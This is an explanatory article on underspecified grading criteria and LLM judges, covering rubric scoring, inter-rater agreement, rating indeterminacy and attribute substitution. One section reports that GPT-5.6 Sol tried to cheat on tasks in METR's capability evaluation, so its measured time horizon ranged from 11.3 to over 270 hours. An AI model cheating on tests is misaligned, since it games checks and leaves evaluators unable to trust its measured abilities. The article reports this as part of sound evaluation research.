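# Underspecified grading criteria and graders that answer an easier question

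## Graders, criteria and verdicts

Grading means judging a piece of work against a stated condition. Examiners grade essays, referees grade journal submissions, and programmers have long graded code by running it against tests. Since about 2023, a growing share of grading has gone to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can take a condition written in ordinary English and return a verdict on almost any text.

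In an invented example, a user tells a medical chatbot that her chest has felt tight since the morning and her left arm feels heavy, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that tightness like this often comes from muscle strain, that rest may help, and that she could see a doctor if it hasn't gone away by next week. The chatbot's developer has written the condition "advises the user to seek care". A grading program receives the exchange and the condition and returns "met".

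The user's message is the task, and the chatbot's reply is the response. The developer's condition is the criterion, and a list of criteria, often with points attached, is a rubric. The program is the grader, and "met" is its verdict. The verdict is right if the developer only wanted to know whether the reply mentions a doctor. But these symptoms may mean a heart attack, and a physician would probably fail a reply that puts off care for a week. The criterion is underspecified because its wording allows both readings.

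Real graders face nearly the same question. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small LLMs label thousands of answers from medical chatbots. One of the yes-or-no questions was whether the writer recommends that the patient come into a clinic, urgent care or an emergency room, and the question didn't specify how soon.

### Kinds of machine grader

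A machine grader is any automated grader, and its input limits what its verdict can be about.

The simplest kind of grader is an exact-match program, which compares the text of the response with a reference answer, perhaps after removing spaces and punctuation. This suits short answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM-8K (school arithmetic problems) among the benchmarks that software can mark this way. An exact-match grader has no access to the reasoning behind an answer, and it will fail "one half" against a reference of "0.5" unless a programmer has foreseen the case.

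A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and passes it if the outputs match the expected ones. It does not check the program against the written description of what the software should do.

Formal proof checkers, such as Lean's, take a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and verify that every step follows from the rules of logic. They are about as trustworthy as a grader can be on that criterion. But a checker is not given the English problem that the formal statement is supposed to express, so it can't verify that the two match.

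To build a program that scores student essays, developers usually fit a statistical model to essays that human markers have already scored. The program then predicts the mark a human would give a new essay. Older systems worked from countable features such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, while later ones use neural networks. The marking criteria often affect the program only through the marks in the training data.

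An LLM judge is an LLM that a developer has prompted to grade responses. It receives the criterion in words, so it can grade open-ended responses that a string comparison can't. For the same reason, the criterion's wording matters much more than it does with other graders.

### Prompting an LLM judge

Zheng and colleagues described three grading formats that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and assigns a score. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while absolute scores tend to drift when the judge model changes.

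The choice of format can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, then their strongest judge, pairs of very similar answers and swapped their order. It gave a consistent result only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 with a reference solution. In at least one case, it misjudged answers to a problem it could solve when asked separately. The models are old and the samples tiny, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges.

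Prompts for single-answer grading often combine several criteria into one score. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A clear but false reply and an accurate but muddled one might both get a 6, and nobody could tell from the score which was which.

Marking a rubric item by item avoids this. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for such grading, calls the judge separately for each criterion to reduce the risk that a good impression on one quality affects the verdict on another. Criteria may be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels, such as 1 to 5) or nominal (unordered categories), and the judge may also answer that it cannot assess the item.

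*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a full prompt of this kind. The judge receives the conversation and one rubric item, and must return a short explanation followed by true or false. If the item has several parts, all of them must hold for the verdict to be "true". Examples after "such as" are optional. If the item describes a fault, "true" means the fault is present. The prompt includes a case similar to the chest-pain one, in which a user asks about going to hospital if unconscious and the item is "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious".

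The verdicts then add up to a score:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, which is negative for faults, and zₖ is 1 if the judge found the criterion met and 0 if not. Suppose the rubric for the chest-pain reply gives 5 points for advising care, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for false reassurance. If the judge finds the criteria for care and false reassurance met, but not the one for other symptoms, the reply scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge finds the care criterion not met either, the reply scores −4/8, or −0.5. The judge's reading of one phrase can therefore change the score by more than half of the maximum.

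Developers can also ask a grader to rate each item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with both kinds of verdict. Ratings led to the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, though they were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. The study measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger LLMs, without human labels.

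### Where LLM judges are in use

Benchmarks are the most familiar use. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade reports from three AI research tools on 65 questions with 931 criteria in all. Both judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one judge.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The model produces several responses to a question (eight, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues), the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge regularly passed replies like the one about chest pain, the model would learn to write more of them.

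Student work is a third area. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on long-form answers to college chemistry questions. Human graders had marked these answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The model matched the human mark on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% when given five worked examples. A much smaller 2024 model trained specifically on this task had reached 86.8%.

Medical researchers have taken up LLM judges quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies that used them on health-related text, with 7 published in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Some of this work is safety screening. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a test of three judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The criteria include whether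 a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to help. Similarly, in content moderation, the criterion is a clause of a platform's policy, and the work being judged is a post or a chatbot's reply.

### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Zhang and colleagues measure this by giving a judge the same response and criterion five times and counting how often pairs of verdicts match. A grader is valid if its verdict is about the right thing. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting LLM judges, borrows its account of validity from the social sciences, where researchers must measure abstractions such as democracy. On this account, a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to the concept they are supposed to assess.

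A grader can easily be reliable but invalid. A program that returns "met" whenever a reply contains the word "doctor" will always give the same verdict on the same reply. But it will pass "there is no need to see a doctor" and fail "call an ambulance now".

LLM judges can have a milder form of the same fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly stable, and that most tests of LLM judges check only for stability. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's style and should have left the verdict the same. Others changed the claim itself, for example by stretching a finding about one river basin to all basins, and should have changed the verdict in a direction decided by human annotators. With the judges set to a comparable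 level of stability, the verdict held on 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered and changed on only 31.9% of those that should. The study covers one rather subtle property, and judges may do better on more obvious ones. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither rate constrains the other, so a high score on the first kind of edit does not imply a high score on the second.

### Agreement and kappa

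In practice people usually check a grader by comparing it with another grader, often a human one. Agreement is the share of cases on which the two give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians, A and C, classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
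|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They give the same verdict on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, so agreement is 0.85. Some of that would occur even if both were guessing, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each grader gave verdicts at random but at their own overall rates. A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45%, so p_e = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most possible beyond chance. Kappa is therefore 0.33/0.48, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

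The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If one grader fails all of 100 replies and another fails 98, they agree on 98%, but p_e is also 0.98, so kappa is 0. In a similar case from Liu and colleagues, two judges agreed on 97.58% of verdicts about whether an answer suggests a medical resource such as a test or a specialist referral, but kappa was 0.000 because nearly every verdict was "no". On the question about coming into a clinic or emergency room, the same two judges agreed on only 16.42% of answers because one returned "yes" almost every time. Both were small models, and larger ones can do much better. In the psychosis study, the three judges reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against a human consensus.

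However, a low kappa does not always mean the grading is poor. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts who checked the same annotations agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.067. The paper attributes the low value to the dominance of one label and prefers a version of kappa that fixes p_e at 0.5, which gives 0.853. That version can give a high score to graders who never notice the rare case. What Vanbelle and colleagues call positive agreement is often more informative, as it measures agreement only on the verdict of interest. For the two obstetricians, it is 0.80 on "abnormal".

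Even a good kappa against human graders shows only that the two sets of verdicts tend to match. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as humans agreed with each other, and many developers took this as justification for using LLM judges. Chen and colleagues later showed that simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in one of the same datasets. A grader can therefore reach some agreement with humans while ignoring the substance of the answers.

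When a criterion is loosely worded, a grader can answer a similar question that is easier to check and report the result as its verdict on the intended question. This can happen even when verdicts are stable and agreement is high, so anyone who relies on the grades needs another way to find out which question the grader answered.

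## What makes a criterion underspecified

A criterion is underspecified on a case if two admissible readings of the criterion give different verdicts. A reading is admissible if both the wording and the context allow it. When people call a criterion underspecified without mentioning a case, they mean that it is underspecified on at least one.

A criterion can be clear for some replies and ambiguous for others, which is easy to overlook. For example, "advises the user to seek care" could cover any advice to get medical help, or only advice to get it in time. Under both readings, "call an ambulance now" passes and "you don't need a doctor" fails. But if the user needs urgent care, a reply that suggests seeing a doctor next week passes only under the first reading. A developer who tests the criterion only on the first two replies will find nothing wrong with it.

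Whether a criterion is underspecified also depends on which readings count as admissible. The wording "seek care" doesn't exclude a visit next week for a suspected heart attack, so both this loose reading and the stricter one are admissible unless the context makes the purpose of the verdict clear. A physician might object that nobody in medicine would read the phrase so loosely. On that view the criterion has one reading, and a grader that passes a reply recommending such a visit has made a mistake.

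### Where the second reading comes from

A word is ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word has a single meaning with an unclear boundary. The standard example is "tall", since no particular height makes a person tall. Many criteria have both problems. If a rubric writer decides that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, graders still have to decide how upsetting a reply must be before it counts.

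Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, draw the same distinction for tasks used to test language models. In a synthetic experiment, they found that scoring against a single correct answer underestimates a model's true performance when some items have more than one correct answer.

A criterion can also leave out a condition. The wording of "advises the user to seek care" is clear, but the writer didn't specify how soon the user should seek it. The same problem occurs in programming when a test suite checks a requirement missing from the task description.

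Unstated conventions are harder to spot, because people who share a convention don't notice that they are using it. Most readers would decide at once whether "a number between 1 and 10" includes 10, but they would not all give the same answer. Some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős circulate in wording that a newcomer would take literally, while specialists mentally correct it.

Finally, two clear criteria can conflict. Suppose a rubric requires a chatbot's replies about medicines to be brief and to list every known side effect. A grader can easily check either condition, but if the grader must return one overall verdict on a long, complete reply, the verdict depends on which condition has priority, which the rubric leaves undefined.

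### Hard criteria, noisy graders and discretion

When a criterion is underspecified, two graders can know everything relevant about a case and still reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Disagreement between graders is the usual sign of an underspecified criterion, but it has other causes, such as a criterion that is hard to apply. For example, "the proof is correct" normally has one reading, yet two referees may argue for months over whether a long proof meets it. One of them is wrong, and more knowledge or time would show which, but rewording the criterion would not help.

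Noise is variation within a single grader, such as passing a reply and later failing the same one. Repeating the question reveals noise but not underspecification, because a grader may interpret the criterion the same way every time.

Discretion is a harder case because it fits the definition. If an exam board lets examiners award up to five marks for style at their discretion, one may give 2 and another 4 for the same essay, and both have done what the board asked. Lawmakers and diplomats also leave wording open on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention treaty clauses that states with different interests can sign only because the wording doesn't settle their differences, and the old legal puzzle of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In these cases the writer has left someone else to choose the interpretation. A judge who decides about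 the ambulance must usually give reasons, and a higher court may reverse the decision. Discretion becomes a problem when a grader makes such a choice without permission and the person who uses the verdict doesn't know a choice was made.

### A survey of 202 graders

Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft (2011), in *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades*, tested how much competent graders can disagree about trivial work. The 202 graders were scientists and educators from all grade levels, recruited at assessment workshops in three American states and among the judges of a national student competition. They scored invented students' answers to the instruction "simplify the fraction" on a scale from 0 to 5.

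Student A wrote that 16/64 = 1/4, and more than 77% of the graders gave this full credit. Student B also reached 1/4, but by crossing out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer here. Over 20% of the graders gave B no points, 32% gave full credit, and the rest split almost evenly between 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Whatever mark a grader gave B, at least 65% of the others gave a different one.

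The graders' comments make the source of the spread fairly clear. Those who gave no credit wrote that B had shown he couldn't simplify fractions, and some added that a coincidence deserves no reward. Many who gave full credit wrote that the correct answer was enough. Others gave B the benefit of the doubt, supposing that he had solved the problem properly and drawn his slashes carelessly. Another argument was that A might have used the same bad method without showing it, so it was fair to give both the same mark. "Simplify the fraction" doesn't specify whether the points are for the answer or the method, and nobody had told the graders which. Difficulty can't explain much of the spread, since a scientist can simplify 16/64. Noise may explain some of it, but the survey can't show how much because nobody marked the same answer twice under the same instruction.

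Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft then gave the graders three answers from each student, worth 15 points in total. A simplified 16/64, 25/75 and 13/39 correctly. B crossed out matching digits each time and got 1/4, 2/7 and 1/9. Almost 86% of the graders now gave A full marks, and a similar share gave B 5 points or fewer. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft conclude that more evidence about the student's method made the graders more consistent. That is probably right, but a grader who counts correct answers would give B 5 points, and one who marks the method would give 0. Both scores count as "5 or fewer", so the graders may still have been split as before.

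The last step changed only the instruction. The graders marked the same sets again, this time assuming the students had been told to "simplify the fractions and show all work". Almost 80% lowered A's mark, some by the full 15 points. B's mark went up more than twice as often as it went down, and almost 20% of the graders now placed B above A. Adding "show all work" introduced a second criterion, following instructions, and each grader had to decide how much weight to give it relative to the ability to simplify fractions.

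In this survey, the same people marked the same answers twice with one visible change, and some may have assumed that the change was supposed to affect their marks. Showing each version to a different group might well have produced a smaller effect, though it's hard to believe there would have been none.

The article ends with a sample rubric that decides in favour of correct answers. Under it, A would get 15 points with or without working, and B, who has one correct answer and shows the same confusion throughout, would get 4. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft don't claim these values are right. They note that a rubric with different values could make grading just as consistent, so consistency doesn't show whether a school should reward the method or the answer.

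### Ambiguity collapse

With 202 graders, the disagreement was visible. A developer who uses a single LLM judge gets one verdict per reply, and a verdict of "met" doesn't show that the criterion could be read another way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. It happens when a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily settle the meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly to include vagueness, but exclude words whose context makes one sense clearly correct.

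In 2023, an Iowa school district screened its library catalogue with ChatGPT, instead of having people review each book, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that refer to such acts. A yes-or-no answer hides both the doubt about how to classify it and the reasons for that doubt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this a loss of residuals, where residuals are the cases that don't fit the categories. They distinguish it from a loss of alternatives, in which the user never learns that a word such as "privacy" has other reasonable definitions.

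OpenAI proposed a rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which different political traditions understand differently. An LLM judge has to interpret these terms somehow to produce a score. Defining them would deal with the ambiguity but could still leave many borderline cases.

Human graders also settle on one reading without mentioning it, as the fraction survey shows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and give three reasons for treating models separately. People send a huge range of questions to the same few systems, so any tendency in how a model reads a word affects a very large number of answers. Users may be more likely to take a model's answer as final, where they would treat a colleague's as an opinion. And institutions that settle meanings usually have procedures, named decision-makers and some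 route of appeal. The argument about scale seems the strongest. The different readings of 202 teachers marking 202 classes at least partly cancel out, whereas one model marking all the classes may apply the same reading to every student.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, a panel of models applied written principles from the AI company Anthropic. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treated the disagreement as a fault and proposed tightening the rules until it went away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the principle has several defensible readings, and would have just as many if every model had returned the same verdict. For anyone who checks graders by agreement, unanimity might even be worse, since it would suggest that the principle had only one reading.

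*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper that doesn't measure how often collapse happens or how much harm follows. It also acknowledges that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. Some of its examples also involve ordinary unreliability. When the American judge Kevin Newsom used an LLM to test whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", the answer was yes under some prompts and no under others, so anyone who asked twice could have found out that the word was in dispute.

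### Rating indeterminacy

Several valid ratings can also be reduced to one before a machine grader is involved, because the form people use to enter labels for testing an LLM judge often allows only one choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater may consider more than one rating correct because the criterion has several valid interpretations. The paper compares forced choice, in which the rater must select one option, with response-set elicitation, in which the rater selects every reasonable option.

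Forcing raters to choose a verdict can hide that some of them find either one reasonable. In an invented example, two panels of ten raters judge whether the chest-pain reply "advises the user to seek care". In Panel 1, five raters think either verdict would be reasonable, but all five pick "unmet" when they have to choose, because it feels safer in a medical setting. No rater in Panel 2 thinks both verdicts are reasonable.

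| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "met" | 3 | 3 |
| Would accept either | 5 | 0 |
| Would accept only "unmet" | 2 | 7 |
| Forced vote (met–unmet) | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Would accept "met" | 8 | 3 |
| Would accept "unmet" | 7 | 7 |

The forced votes are identical, with a majority for "unmet" in both panels, so a judge that returns "met" is scored as wrong in both. In Panel 1, though, eight of the ten raters would have accepted "met", while seven would have accepted "unmet". If the five undecided raters had leaned the other way, the vote would have been 8–2 for "met", even though no one's opinion of the reply had changed.

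The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), expresses this as an equation:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable verdicts when they rate carefully, E describes their slips of attention, F describes how they choose when more than one verdict seems reasonable to them, and O is the forced vote. For Panel 1, θ* is 0.3 for "met" only, 0.5 for either and 0.2 for "unmet" only. If there are no slips and F assigns all the undecided raters to "unmet", O is 0.3 for "met" and 0.7 for "unmet". Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, nobody can recover θ* from O unless the form has an option for every set of acceptable verdicts. Without those options, different opinions can produce the same vote, as they did in the two panels.

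They call a rating task underspecified when the form has fewer options than there are sets of acceptable verdicts. This is narrower than the definition at the start of this section. Adding a "maybe" box for raters to tick whenever both answers seem reasonable would let them record the ambiguity, and would make the task fully specified under the narrower definition. The words "seek care" would still be as vague as before.

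An underspecified criterion can affect which judge a developer should choose. The first version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues tested five LLMs on a public collection of online comments rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge's decision to keep or remove a comment matched the human raters' decision. With the share set at zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. With the share set at 30%, the figures were 55% and 84%. A developer who chose the judge that agreed most often with the majority label would have picked Sonnet both times.

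Mistral's figures are about what one would expect from a judge that calls nearly everything toxic, since such a judge would do well whenever nearly everything counts as toxic. This reversal is better evidence that the ranking depends on an unrecorded quantity than that Mistral was the better judge. The final version of the paper covers more ground, with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs. In it, Guerdan and colleagues report that, in the worst case, judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen by their own method.

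### How many raters a benchmark needs

If people read a criterion differently, one or two raters per item will often be too few to show it. But extra ratings cost money that a developer could spend on extra items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for a budget of N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item.

They ran simulations instead of hiring raters. For each item, the program draws a set of probabilities for the possible labels, in proportions fitted to real data. The simulated humans and a simulated Model A both draw their labels from these probabilities. Model B draws from the same probabilities mixed with noise, so it is worse than A by construction. They measured how often an evaluation with a given N and K would detect the difference. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1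 to 500, with 1,000 repetitions of each.

The answer depends heavily on how the evaluation scores a model. Under majority-vote accuracy, a model is right on an item if its most common label matches the humans' most common label. Total variation compares the full spread of labels on each item by adding up the gaps between the share of humans and the share of model responses that chose each label. If the humans split 6–4 and all ten of the model's responses give the more popular label, the model is right under majority-vote accuracy but has a total variation distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

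This table lists the smallest budget that detected the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with the best K for that budget, when noise made up 30% of Model B's mixture:

| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
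| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For majority-vote accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. Adding raters makes the majority label more stable for both models, which helps the worse model catch up, and it leaves money for fewer items. For total variation, the best number of raters per item was never below 40. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, that the usual 1, 3 or 5 raters are often insufficient and that evaluators often need more than 10. They also say that the advice changes with the metric, as the table shows.

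The very large values of K call for caution because they leave so few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight items at 120 raters each, and a budget of 250 covers one item at 240 raters. That can work in a simulation where Model B gets the same kind of noise on every item, but no one could assess a chatbot's safety from so few conversations. The best K also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval at the same budgets, the best K for total variation fell to between 1 and 8. They have not checked the results against newly collected ratings because, they say, their laboratory couldn't afford to collect them.

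Other studies offer support both for rating more items and for collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't contradict a recommendation of ten or more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible within a fixed budget. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the simulation also accounted for each rater's habits across items. With one scoring method, this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

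When a criterion is loosely worded, using more raters can reveal disagreement, such as a 6–4 split, that a majority label would hide. But the vote count doesn't show why the raters disagreed. The four dissenters may have read the criterion differently, made a mistake, or been willing to accept either verdict, and a hundred more forced-choice votes would not distinguish these possibilities. An evaluator would have to ask the raters what they took the criterion to mean.

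### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

"The model completed the task" looks like a criterion that needs no raters at all. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in some runs, and the result depended on what METR did with them:

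| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest value's confidence interval. That interval covers only sampling error under one scoring rule, not the effect of changing the rule. The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. It would also be behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

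METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so its own criterion is specified and gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. But a reader who sees "time horizon" in a headline may not know that rule, and the words "completed the task" don't state it. The rule matters more because the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so the scoring of a few runs can change the estimate substantially. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Using other evidence as well, it judged that the model was not far above the best systems of the time.

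## What it means to answer an easier question

When a criterion has two admissible readings, a grader could apply either. Psychologists have studied a related habit in people, who often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) call this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited*. A person who has to judge one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead judges a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), and reports the result as a judgment of the first. Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the idea.

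### Attribute substitution in people

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. A person may answer according to how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. This happens only if the target attribute is hard to access, a related attribute is easy to access, and the person's slower, more deliberate thinking does not reject the answer.

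The last condition often holds. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked how much the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at Michigan.

What came just before also affects which attribute is easy to access. In a 1988 survey, college students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had gone on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first.

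In the best-known direct test, from 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky invented a graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent but not creative, liked neat systems and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They learned that a psychologist had based the description on dubious personality tests when Tom was in high school.

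Such weak evidence should count for little, so the third group should have relied mainly on the size of each field. Kahneman and Tversky had deliberately made Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, and the correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65. A sensible ranking by likelihood would therefore have been roughly the reverse of the ranking by resemblance. Instead, the third group's ranking was almost the same as the first group's, with a correlation of 0.97, although the two groups had been asked different questions. These figures compare group averages over only nine fields, so they don't show how any one participant reasoned, but such a close match seems unlikely to be an accident.

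### Did the participants hear a different question?

Critics of the theory reply that participants may have correctly answered the question as they understood it. In the previous section's terms, the experimenters' question was underspecified and the participants chose an admissible reading.

Most of this dispute has been about Linda, another invented character, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. In one group, 85% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller" for how well it fitted her. In another group, 89% gave the same ranking for probability. That second ranking must be wrong if "probability" has its mathematical meaning, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that people infer nonmathematical meanings from such questions, and that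 these intelligent inferences only look like errors. "Probable" can mean something like "plausible", and "bank tellers and feminists" can mean all the tellers plus all the feminists.

The two sides then ran experiments together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, which avoids the word "probable". They also compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the second wording to remove the effect. Kahneman's prediction held in two of three experiments for Linda and in one of three for a second character, James.

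Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one wording. On average, participants thought that about 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, but 19 were "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 were "bank tellers and are feminists". The clearer wording made no detectable difference, so ambiguity in "and" doesn't explain the Linda result. For James, estimates were slightly lower for the combined description than for the single one, so the Linda result doesn't generalise as well as its fame suggests.

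Kahneman concedes part of the critics' point. In another study, participants' estimates of the probability that the home team would win a basketball game had a correlation of 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength. He accepts that it's not unreasonable to read a question about who will probably win as a question about who is stronger. This correlation is even higher than the one in the Tom W. experiment, so a high correlation alone doesn't show whether people substituted an easier question or fairly interpreted a loose one.

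Better evidence comes from questions that are hard to read in more than one way. Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, 9 of which were broken. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, while people who saw both offered more for the larger. Kahneman's explanation is that people who see one set judge the average quality of its pieces instead of their total value. Ambiguity in "what would you pay?" would not easily explain the lower price.

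### A definition that depends only on verdicts

Kahneman's account includes the claim that people fail to notice they are answering a different question. That claim makes no sense for a test suite and would be very hard to check for an LLM, so a definition that covers every grader has to rely on verdicts.

Let q(x) be the correct answer to the intended question on case x, let q′(x) be the correct answer to an easier question, and let g(x) be the grader's verdict. The grader substitutes q′ for q if:

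- g(x) matches q′(x), apart from occasional slips, including on cases where q(x) and q′(x) differ;
- q′ takes less knowledge or work to settle than q;
- the verdict reaches its users as an answer to q, with no notice of the change.

If the only verdicts are "met" and "unmet", a grader whose verdict is right for q′ must be wrong about q in any case where the two questions have different answers. But a single wrong verdict is weak evidence of substitution, which is a pattern over many cases, including ones the grader hasn't graded yet.

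One question is easier than another, in the sense used here, if answering it requires less work, even if the grader is a machine that never experiences difficulty. For example, whether a summary is fluent is an easier question than whether it is faithful, because a grader can judge fluency from the summary alone but has to compare each claim with the source text to judge faithfulness.

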